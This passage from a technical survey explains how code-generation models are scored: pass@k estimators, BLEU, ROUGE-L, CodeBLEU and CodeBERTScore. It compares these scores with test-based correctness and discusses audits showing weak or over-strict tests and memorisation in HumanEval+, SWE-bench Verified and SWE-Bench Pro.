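C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts the ways to choose k of the n answers, and the numerator counts those that include only wrong answers. Their ratio is the chance of picking no correct answer.

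Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share of correct answers. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers and 21 ways to choose five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every set of k answers includes a correct one and the result is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

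Chen and colleagues warn that using 1 − (1 − c/n)^k instead, which gives 0.83 for k = 5, produces a biased estimate. Suppose a model is right half the time, so the chance that at least one of two answers passes is 0.75. An evaluator who draws two answers will find none, one or two correct with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The biased formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.625. The correct formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

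For k above 1, pass@k also depends on how the correct answers are spread across problems. A model that gets 5 of 10 answers right on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@5 of 0.996. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass@5 is only 0.50.

### Why compare overlap scores with Pass@1

BLEU and ROUGE-L usually score one answer per problem, and so does Pass@1. Pass@k allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes the tests. Codex's pass rate on HumanEval was 28.8% with one attempt and 72.3% with 100. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having someone who already knows the tests pick the best of the k answers. Users normally don't have that help, and overlap scoring doesn't involve such a choice unless the researcher takes the best BLEU score out of k.

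Papers can calculate Pass@1 differently. Some average over randomly sampled answers, while others, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), take a single answer with the randomness switched off. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports both for the model WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval without randomness and 61.6% with it.

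Researchers may also use some tests to choose the answer before they score it. APPS problems come with three worked examples, which Chen and colleagues used to filter 1,000 attempts per problem. On introductory problems, a single attempt passed all the tests 4.14% of the time without the filter and 22.78% with it. To compare BLEU with Pass@1 fairly, researchers should compute both on the same answers.

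### Compilation rate and the share of tests passed

Compilation rate is the share of answers that compile or, in Python, parse. It is easy to compute because nobody has to write tests, but it doesn't measure whether a program works. A model could reach 100% by answering every request with a function that returns zero. In the table above, three of the four answers parse, but only one works.

The average share of tests passed gives partial credit to faulty code. If the tests for the age function use the ages 10, 17, 18 and 40, the faulty version with `>` passes three of the four and scores 75%. A function that returns `False` for every age scores 50%, although it does nothing useful.

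Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, report Pass@1 and the average share of tests passed for five small open models. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 75.61% of the problems and passed 84.51% of the tests on average. On HumanEval+, a version with many more tests, it solved only 66.46% of the problems but passed 86.15% of the tests. Before further training, all five models had a lower Pass@1 but a higher average share on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. This is likely because a program that mishandles one rare case can still pass most of the hundreds of added tests.

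The average share of tests passed depends heavily on which tests the evaluator included, and it can be high even when a third of the programs are wrong. When very few programs pass every test, it varies less from run to run than the share of complete passes, so the APPS researchers reported it. Chen and colleagues counted only complete passes.

### Web requests, random numbers and arrays

It is easy to write a test for a function that takes a number and returns a number, but much everyday code is harder to check. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced ODEX, a benchmark built from 945 questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Just over half of the solutions use at least one library, a package of ready-made code.

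Some of these solutions send a request to a website. A test can't depend on the site being online, so ODEX uses a mock, a stand-in that always returns the status code for a successful request. This makes the test safe to run and gives the same result each time. But a program that contacts the wrong address could pass unless the test checks the address.

Other solutions produce random output. Code that should pick random whole numbers from 3 to 5 has no single correct result, so the test checks that every number is a whole number in that range. A program that always returns 4 would pass this test.

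Even checking whether two results are equal can need special treatment. NumPy, a library for numerical work, compares arrays item by item, so `a == b` gives an array of true and false values, and a test that expects a single value stops with an error. ODEX instead uses `np.array_equal(a, b)`, which returns one true or false value for the whole comparison.

This work needs people who know the libraries, so the team gave applicants a trial task and hired four computer science students out of 20. The students wrote 1,707 tests, or 1.8 per problem, compared with 7.7 for HumanEval and 13.2 for APPS. They ran every test on the reference solution and kept only the tests it passed. This confirms that each test accepts one correct program, but not that it accepts other correct programs or catches wrong ones.

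### Tests that let wrong programs through

In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured this second weakness in HumanEval. ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs from each reference solution. A program then altered these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to make about 1,000 more per problem. A carefully checked reference solution provided the expected result for each input. Using a separate solution matters because a model that writes tests to fit its own faulty code may make the same mistake in both, as Moumoula and colleagues warn.

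HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on HumanEval+. One problem asks for the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed the original tests because their small numbers happened to come out sorted, but it failed when Liu and colleagues tried the list 6, 8, 1.

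The ranking of models also changed. ChatGPT scored higher than Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval (73.2% to 71.3%) but lower on HumanEval+ (63.4% to 67.1%). Thin tests can therefore cause the same ranking errors as BLEU. They also affect research on BLEU itself, because a study that uses the original tests to separate correct programs from incorrect ones will misclassify some.

Most of the added tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per problem, partly by checking which tests caught other models' mistakes, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set. They also found that 18 of the 164 reference solutions were faulty. One, meant to check dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999. An exact copy of that faulty solution would get the maximum BLEU and ROUGE-L scores.

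Newer benchmarks set larger tasks but have the same weakness. In SWE-bench, published in 2023, a model gets a bug report or feature request from a real Python project and must write a patch, a change to the project's code. The tests come from the developers' own fix. Some must fail before the patch and pass after it, while others must pass both times, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had screened for flaws.

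*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines patches written by three tools and accepted on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix. The tests found differences in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

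A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. One was meant to fix a geometry function that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The patch switched the check off in the situation described in the bug report, so the function then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. The researchers estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong and that the tools' scores are about six percentage points too high.

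In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure with more aggressive tests. They wrote tests for code that existing tests never ran, then had a language model generate plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading systems (2,184 of 11,041). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

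Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, a model must change how a program passes a database password to another program. The original test uses only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed it fail a new test with a password that isn't text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text and the developers' own fix converts the password to text. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention other kinds of password. Wu and colleagues caution that added tests can reject valid patches as well as expose faults, and that error rates from different samples of patches shouldn't be pooled. The 11% and 19.78% therefore don't form a range for the true error rate.

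### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require something the task never mentioned. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the model must change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show type hints, which note what kind of value each variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose. A patch that does the job with a differently named function fails before any test has run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example from an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

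Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. The 138 tasks were chosen because a strong model struggled with them, so these rates don't carry over to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

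Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in November 2026. They used two language models to judge, from each task's description and tests, whether a reasonable correct patch could fail. They flagged the 23% of tasks for which both models answered yes. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those without. The 30 leading systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

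Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. That would raise the leading systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points. But looser tests also let more wrong patches pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected failed to handle a case that the original test had rightly checked. They therefore treat the gains as an upper limit.

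One audit of the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified lowered the top score by 16.6 points, while another suggests that scores could be up to 12 points too low. Both can be partly right, because some tasks have tests that are too weak and others have tests that are too strict. The errors may not cancel out, since systems differ in which tasks they solve. Nearly all of the 30 systems changed rank in each audit.

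The problem goes beyond SWE-bench. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major flaw in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. These figures are rougher than those from human audits. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of 21 flaws that the maintainers had fixed independently, and some of its other findings there did not hold up when people checked them.

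### Where SWE-bench stands now

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because models had been trained on the answers. The tasks and fixes are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the developers' patches or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, so passing was closer to matching a reference answer than to solving the problem. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the project's release notes.

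OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The flaws include tests that are too strict or check too little, and task descriptions that are incomplete or misleading.

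If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes could come from tests that check too little, and others from lucky guesses or memorised fixes. A score near 80% is therefore weak evidence that a model can properly solve 80% of such tasks.

Other researchers have since released a corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. It may have missed other tasks with this problem. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 31% of the 656 public tasks outside those 75 as over-strict, although nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly flag tasks on this benchmark.

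## What happened when BLEU and ROUGE were compared with test results

Tests have flaws, but researchers can still check overlap scores against them. A score can be good for separating correct programs from wrong ones but bad for ranking whole models, or the reverse.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a paper about filling gaps in stories, gives a formula for each comparison. In these formulas, m models each answer the same n problems, X contains the overlap scores, and Y contains the human grades or, for code, the test results.

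Single answers: r = (1/n) × the sum of corr(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) over all problems i

Models: r = corr(X̄, Ȳ)

Here corr(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) is the correlation across the m answers to problem i, while X̄ and Ȳ list each model's average over all n problems. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures have no linear relationship. Studies of code often pool programs from many problems instead of calculating a correlation for each problem, which is simpler, but differences between the problems can obscure the result.

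### Do programs that pass score higher?

The early evidence comes from models that are long out of date. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and wrong Codex programs overlapped. They based this on plots for four randomly chosen HumanEval problems, with 200 answers each. They also reported that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

Comparing answers to the same problem is a strong design, because an unusual reference solution affects the scores of correct and wrong programs alike. But the paper shows only four of the 164 problems and doesn't report how often a wrong program gets a higher BLEU score than a correct one. HumanEval's tests also miss some wrong programs, which would make a real difference in BLEU between correct and wrong programs look smaller.

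Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that passing and failing answers to the 945 Stack Overflow questions in ODEX had almost the same BLEU scores. They saw a similar pattern for ROUGE, METEOR, ChrF and CodeBLEU. Reference solutions to the English questions average about 18 tokens. By the formula for a single substitution, one wrong token in the middle of an otherwise exact copy of that length lowers BLEU from 1 to about 0.84. Correct answers that differed from the reference in style probably lost at least as much.

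The most detailed recent test is in *Beyond BLEU* (May 2026), the study of decompilation, which means translating machine instructions back into programs. Näumann and colleagues used Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, to generate 1,024 random C programs instead of writing unit tests. Each program does a series of calculations and outputs a checksum, a number computed from the intermediate values. If a translated program makes an error in these calculations, its checksum will almost certainly differ from the original's.

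The researchers compiled each program twice, once without optimisation (O0) and once with heavy optimisation (O3). LLM Compiler, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, translated the resulting instructions into LLVM code, an intermediate form between source code and machine instructions. They then compiled and ran each translation, and counted it as a pass if its checksum matched the original's. To calculate BLEU, they compared the original machine instructions with those compiled from the translation.

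| Level | Score | Mean for passes | Mean for failures | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| O0 | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| O0 | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| O3 | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| O3 | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| O3 | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

BLEU-1 counts only single tokens, and BLEU-4 is the usual version. At O0, none of the scores helps identify the correct translations, and BLEU-1 is slightly higher for the failures. At O3, the scores give a weak signal. If the scores of passing and failing translations follow bell curves with the same spread, a correlation of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen pass has a higher CodeBLEU than a randomly chosen failure about 72% of the time, compared with about 61% for BLEU-4 and 50% for guessing. The paper's conclusion that such scores "fail to predict functional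 accuracy" therefore fits the O0 results better than the O3 results.

One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong translation can score well. The machine instruction `lea` calculates a memory address without reading what is stored there. A decompiler that treats it as a read produces a program that behaves differently from the original, though its text is almost the same as a correct translation.

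The correlations cover only the translations that compiled, because the others produced no machine instructions to compare. That leaves 566 of the 1,024 programs at O0, of which 338 passed, and 919 at O3, of which 643 passed. Giving the translations that didn't compile a BLEU of zero would raise the correlations, but a compiler can find those failures without BLEU. The random programs also don't look like code that people write, and the results come from one model in a single run. But the researchers could label every program automatically, without relying on a hand-written test suite that might miss a case.

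*CONCUR* (2026) reports similar results for concurrent programs, which do several things at once and may fail only when events happen in a particular order. Correct programs had a higher median CodeBLEU (0.536), but the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially. The paper also reports that the average for passing programs was barely above the average for all programs. That comparison understates the difference between passing and failing programs because the passing programs are in both groups. If half of all programs pass, the reported gap is half the gap between passing and failing programs.

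In these four studies, the BLEU scores of passing and failing programs differ modestly or not at all. None of the studies supports using BLEU to decide whether a particular program works.

### Do the scores put models in the right order?

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* contains the best-known case of BLEU ranking models wrongly. In 2021 the researchers fine-tuned several models and tested them on 5,000 problems. They calculated BLEU for each answer against every human solution to the problem and kept the highest score. The table compares the smallest model, GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters), with the much stronger GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The numbers of solved problems are calculated from the published percentages.

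| Problems | GPT-2 0.1B: BLEU | GPT-2 0.1B: solved | GPT-Neo 2.7B: BLEU | GPT-Neo 2.7B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (1,000) | 26.8 | 10 | 27.1 | 39 |
| Interview (3,000) | 29.7 | 10 | 29.1 | 17 |
| Competition (1,000) | 30.2 | 0 | 29.3 | 0 |

The weaker model has the higher BLEU score on the interview and competition problems, which make up four-fifths of the test set. But BLEU ranks the two models correctly on the introductory problems, where they differ most. Every gap in BLEU is smaller than one point. Neither model solved any competition problems, although GPT-Neo passed a larger share of the individual tests (6.5% against 4.4%).

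With so few solved problems, the test results are also uncertain. GPT-Neo passed 18 problems that had only two or three tests, and the researchers found that 9 of those passes were false. APPS is therefore good evidence that BLEU can miss a large difference in ability, but weaker evidence that BLEU systematically prefers bad models.

Bug fixing shows a clearer failure. *FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) collected faulty solutions to programming contests, together with the same person's later, accepted solution. A model must repair the faulty program, and the repair is often tiny. In one Java program, the product of two whole numbers was too large for the type `int`, and changing `int` to `long` in two places fixed it.

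The researchers' baseline returned the faulty program unchanged. They compared it with two trained models, PLBART and CodeT5, each with and without the contest site's verdict on the program, such as "wrong answer" or "compilation error".

| Method, Java programs | BLEU | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return the faulty program unchanged | 80.28 | 0% |
| PLBART | 58.49 | 7.51% |
| PLBART with the verdict | 59.84 | 8.43% |
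| CodeT5 | 62.31 | 8.65% |
| CodeT5 with the verdict | 62.54 | 10.94% |

The baseline that left the programs unchanged had the highest BLEU by almost 18 points, and it also came first in Python, with 68.55. CodeBLEU wrongly ranked it first in both languages too. The baseline can't pass the tests because its programs had already failed, so weak tests don't explain the result.

Without the first row, however, BLEU puts the four Java systems in the right order. In Python it orders four of the six pairs of systems correctly. Haque and colleagues computed BLEU on the whole test set but ran the tests on only two program pairs per problem, so the scores come from different samples. Even so, BLEU seems to have been much better at ranking trained models against each other than at ranking a trained model against a copying script.

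*EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison by number of models. The researchers asked language models to write code that controls an X-ray instrument. They ran each program and its reference in a simulator, recorded every change to the motors and the temperature, and lined up the two records. The functional score gives most weight to making the right changes in the right order, and some to timing and temperature. A stricter pass-or-fail version requires a close match on all of these.

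On 20 tasks involving loops or conditions, most of the 31 models had a CodeBLEU of 40 to 60%, while functional scores ranged from 0 to about 90%. Athene-v2 and Grok-4 Fast had almost the same CodeBLEU (57.2% and 57.4%), but Athene-v2 passed the strict check 5% of the time and Grok-4 Fast 60%. In one task, the instrument had to measure a grid of points. Athene-v2's code matched the reference except that it used commands that move by a distance instead of commands that move to a position, so most of the measurements were in the wrong place.

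The functional score has a similar problem because it also depends on a reference. On the grid task, GPT-5 measured the points in a zigzag, which is valid and moves the motors less, but scored only 65%. Two human scientists scored 93.5% and 84.6% on the full set of tasks, but their CodeBLEU scores, 54.1% and 48.6%, were both below Athene-v2's.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues report a "lack of correlation" between the functional score and text-based scores such as CodeBLEU. But in the averages they publish for the 31 models, the functional score and CodeBLEU have a correlation of about 0.85. This falls to about 0.63 without four very weak models, which have functional scores below 7% and CodeBLEU scores of 40% or less.

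*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a few extremely good or bad systems can inflate a correlation in this way, and discusses an alternative, counting how often a score picks the better of two systems. In the EnvTrace results, CodeBLEU picks the better model in about 79% of pairs. Among the 18 models with a functional score of at least 80%, this drops to 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. CodeBLEU is therefore better at telling capable models from very weak ones, which people rarely need a benchmark to do, than at ranking capable models.

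Plain n-gram matching does worse than CodeBLEU in Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*. They tested six models on 1,651 contest problems and reported the n-gram part of CodeBLEU, which is close to ordinary BLEU, separately. These are the results for C++:

| Model | Tests passed | N-gram part | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 57% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
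| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 40% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34% | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The n-gram part of CodeBLEU ranks the 7B model slightly above GPT-4.1-mini, which passes twice as many tests. It also ranks Gemini-2.0-flash above GPT-4.1-mini in all four languages for which the researchers computed it. The full CodeBLEU score separates the two strongest models from the rest but doesn't distinguish between them. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU broadly agrees with correctness when whole models are compared. However, the n-gram part makes up only 10% of their CodeBLEU score, and a weighted n-gram part another 10%, so this agreement is little evidence in favour of BLEU.

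### Evidence in favour of overlap scores

ODEX offers some support for BLEU and ROUGE. The two metrics barely separated passing answers from failing ones, but Wang and colleagues found that both followed the models' pass rates better than METEOR and ChrF did, and varied more from model to model. On the English questions, the three Codex models had Pass@1 scores of 31.9%, 33.6% and 47.2%.

This evidence is limited. The rankings did not match exactly, and the differences in BLEU or ROUGE were mostly out of proportion to the differences in pass rate. A random ranking of three models would be entirely right one time in six. The researchers repeated the comparison for questions in Spanish, Japanese and Russian, but they used the same three models, so the repeats are not independent trials.

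CodeBLEU was low in most of the ODEX comparisons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may not suit short snippets. Van der Vleuten's team did not use it on one-line commands because they are too short for a stable comparison of syntax trees. Code length could explain why BLEU looks better than CodeBLEU in ODEX and worse in PROBE, where each answer is a complete program.

More recent support comes from *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill a gap in existing code. Across sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Pass@1 rose together with both CodeBLEU and edit similarity, which measures how little editing an answer needs to match the reference, though the paper notes that the match was imperfect. The smallest model was also poor at everything, and one very weak model can raise a correlation, as in EnvTrace. Still, such scores are commonly used to compare versions of the same model, and this is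 a fair test of that use.

### How averages can agree when single answers do not

Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. Suppose passing answers have a mean BLEU of 0.52 and failing answers 0.48, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15. A randomly chosen passing answer would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one only about 57% of the time.

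Suppose model A passes on 30% of problems and model B on 60%, and their expected BLEU scores are 0.492 and 0.504. If nothing else differs between them, B will score higher in about 76% of test sets with 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, and in about 96% of those with 1,000 problems. A score can therefore rank two models quite reliably even if it is nearly useless for judging a single answer.

This works only if the other influences on BLEU affect both models equally. If B tends to use variable names that the references don't, and this lowers each answer's score by 0.02, its average falls to 0.484, below A's. A larger test set then makes the wrong ranking more certain. The copying script in FixEval is an extreme case, because its answers have an advantage unrelated to repairing bugs. Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes probably differ less in style than models from different companies,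 which may be one reason the scores did well in *Delulu*.

Average BLEU and pass rate can also rise together across models for a reason that has little to do with correctness. In ODEX, passing and failing answers had almost the same BLEU, so a higher pass rate alone can't have raised a model's average BLEU by much. More likely, the stronger models wrote code that looked more like the references whether or not it worked. A model trained on more code might both solve more problems and write in a more conventional style. BLEU would then track ability until a developer improved one of these without the other.

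Researchers had seen the same split in prose. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between ROUGE and human judgement for single answers, although earlier work had found high correlations for whole systems. ROUGE gave low scores to bad answers, but often to good ones too. The paper also describes a series of summarisation contests in which developers tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries. It warns that a developer can raise ROUGE scores without human judges finding the answers any better.

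Test results can also improve without a significant change in CodeBLEU. In PROBE, Nogueira and colleagues gave models up to two chances to correct a program after seeing an error message or learning that it had failed. Pass@1 rose by 0.05 on average, but CodeBLEU did not change significantly. The corrections were mostly small, such as adding a missing import, which can make a broken program work while changing very little of its text.

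Researchers can avoid most of these problems by relying on pass@k and reporting CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L only alongside it, as *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) does. This works only if readers don't assume that a higher similarity score means a better model.

### Do the scores fall on harder problems?

Models solve fewer hard problems than easy ones, so a score that measures correctness should fall as the problems get harder. In APPS, GPT-Neo's BLEU rose instead, from 27.1 to 29.3. PROBE found the opposite:

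| PROBE difficulty level | 0 (easiest) | 1 | 2 | 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 796 | 520 | 261 | 74 |
| Pass@1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| N-gram part, average | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CodeBLEU, Python | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The choice of score doesn't explain the conflict, because the n-gram part of CodeBLEU fell even more steeply than the full score. The programming language doesn't explain it either, because CodeBLEU also fell for Python, the language APPS uses.

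The two studies define difficulty differently. APPS uses the ratings of the websites that its problems came from. PROBE has no such ratings, so Nogueira and colleagues grouped problems by the length and complexity of their Python reference solutions. Programmers usually have more ways to write a long, complicated program, so a model's answer to a "hard" PROBE problem is less likely to resemble the reference, even if it is correct. Some of the fall in similarity may come from this definition. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the complexity of the solutions, not the difficulty of the problems, but point out that pass rates fell steadily from level to level.

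The APPS levels differ in their source websites as well as in difficulty, and they may also differ in format. Some problems require a function, while others require a complete program that reads input and prints a result. Complete programs contain more routine code that a model can reproduce without solving the problem. If they are more common at the higher levels, BLEU could rise for that reason alone, but the paper doesn't report BLEU scores by format.

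The models also differ greatly in ability. In APPS, GPT-Neo solved so few problems, even at the introductory level, that its BLEU scores come almost entirely from wrong programs. In PROBE, GPT-4.1-mini solved 77% of the easiest problems on the first attempt. Correct answers to simple problems often look alike, which would raise the scores at level 0 and leave them lower at levels where models usually fail. On this explanation, BLEU rose somewhat with correctness in PROBE but couldn't in APPS, because almost none of the programs were correct.

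The number of references may also affect the scores. Both studies use the best match among the available human solutions, and PROBE allows up to 250 per problem and language. If people submitted more solutions to the easy problems, answers to those problems had more chances of a close match. Nogueira and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the high scores in C++, the language with the most references, but they don't report how the number of references varies with difficulty.

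The changes also differ in size, with GPT-Neo's BLEU on APPS rising by 2.2 points out of 100 and the n-gram part in PROBE falling by about three-quarters. A modest difference in formats or references could produce the APPS result, but the fall in PROBE probably has several causes, including the models' real failures on harder problems. To help separate these causes, researchers could run the same models on both sets of problems, with an equal number of references for each problem and difficulty ratings that don't depend on the reference code.

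## Scores that try to capture what code does

BLEU and ROUGE-L give misleading scores on code because they compare text. Researchers have therefore designed measures meant to compare what two programs do, but no such measure can be right about every program.

### Why every score is an approximation

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no checker can always tell whether two programs behave alike. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program P stops, we could give the checker two programs: A, which runs P, ignores the result and returns 6, and B, which just returns 6. A and B behave alike exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's proof.

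Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953 to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Giving the same results as the reference answer is one such property. Strictly, Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, but checking every possible state of a real computer would take far too long.

People can still determine whether some pairs of programs are equivalent, for instance by testing both on every input when there are only a few, or by writing a proof. But a benchmark must score whatever a model writes, and any automatic method that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs. The methods differ in which mistakes they miss and how often.

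### Adding syntax and data flow to BLEU

CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the model's answer with a reference answer in four ways and adds up the results:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The four weights are usually 0.25 each, according to *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Weighted BLEU gives the programming language's keywords, such as `return` and `if`, more weight than other tokens, usually five times as much. A syntax tree shows how a program's expressions nest, and the syntax match is the share of subtrees in the reference's tree that also occur in the answer's. The data-flow match is the equivalent share for links between variables, such as "`x` takes its values from `lst`".

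The line `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 0)` adds up the even numbers in a list. The weighted BLEU here counts each keyword five times when matching single tokens and leaves longer n-grams unweighted. If a model writes 1 instead of 0 in that line, the four parts score as follows.

| Part of CodeBLEU | Score for the wrong digit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | Seven n-grams fail to match |
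| Weighted BLEU | 0.87 | All four keywords match |
| Syntax match | 1 | Both trees have a whole number in that position |
| Data-flow match | 1 | `x` still takes its values from `lst` |
| **CodeBLEU** | **0.94** | Average of the four |

CodeBLEU gives the wrong line a higher score than BLEU does. Its syntax match uses the type of each item in the tree and ignores the digit or name. This is also why Ren and colleagues' function that returned the wrong variable had a perfect syntax match. With the weights in PROBE, which give the two BLEU parts only 10% each, the wrong line would score 0.97.

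CodeBLEU treats renamed variables more fairly than BLEU does. The correct line with `n` in place of `x` rises from 0.41 on BLEU to about 0.71 on CodeBLEU, because its structure and data flow are unchanged, but it still scores well below the wrong line. The correct version with `filter` scores 0.22 on both BLEU parts of CodeBLEU, so even perfect scores on the other two parts would bring its total only to 0.61.

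CodeBLEU can penalise a mistake more than BLEU does if the mistake breaks the syntax. Dong and colleagues changed one comparison in a sorting function from `>` to `=`, which stops the program from running. The broken function scored 0.961 on BLEU and 0.884 on CodeBLEU, while a correct sorting function with different names and an early exit scored only 0.204 and 0.265.

They also found that CodeBLEU agreed less well with test results on datasets with longer programs. Its rank correlation with the share of tests passed was 0.33 where reference answers averaged 24 tokens, and 0.15 where they averaged 86. They suggest this is because longer programs vary more in structure. The finding seems to conflict with the ODEX researchers' suggestion that CodeBLEU works poorly on short snippets, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so length may not be the cause in either case.

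### Comparing vectors instead of tokens

CodeBERTScore instead gives partial credit for tokens that have similar roles. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, to turn each token in the answer and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its surroundings. The input can also include the task description, which influences the vectors but isn't scored.

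The score then measures how closely the vectors in the two programs point in the same direction (their cosine similarity):

Precision = the average, over the answer's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any reference token

Recall = the average, over the reference's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any answer token

Precision and recall combine into an F1 score, as in ROUGE-L, or an F3 score, which gives recall more weight. Zhou, Alon and colleagues give an example in *CodeBERTScore* where the reference function finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU gives a higher score to a function that only reports whether the item is there than to a correct function with a different kind of loop. CodeBERTScore ranks the correct function higher.

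Code with a wrong digit can still score highly. CodeBERT learned its vectors by predicting hidden tokens from the surrounding code, and `0` and `1` often fit in the same places, so their vectors are probably similar. The score ignores brackets and most other punctuation, which leaves 12 tokens in the even-numbers line. If 11 of them match perfectly and the wrong digit's similarity to the right one is 0.9, precision is 0.99. The score may be even less sensitive to a wrong comparison operator. Zhou and colleagues describe removing all symbols except arithmetic operators. Taken literally, that removes `>` and `>=`, so swapping them would affect the score only through the vectors of nearby tokens.

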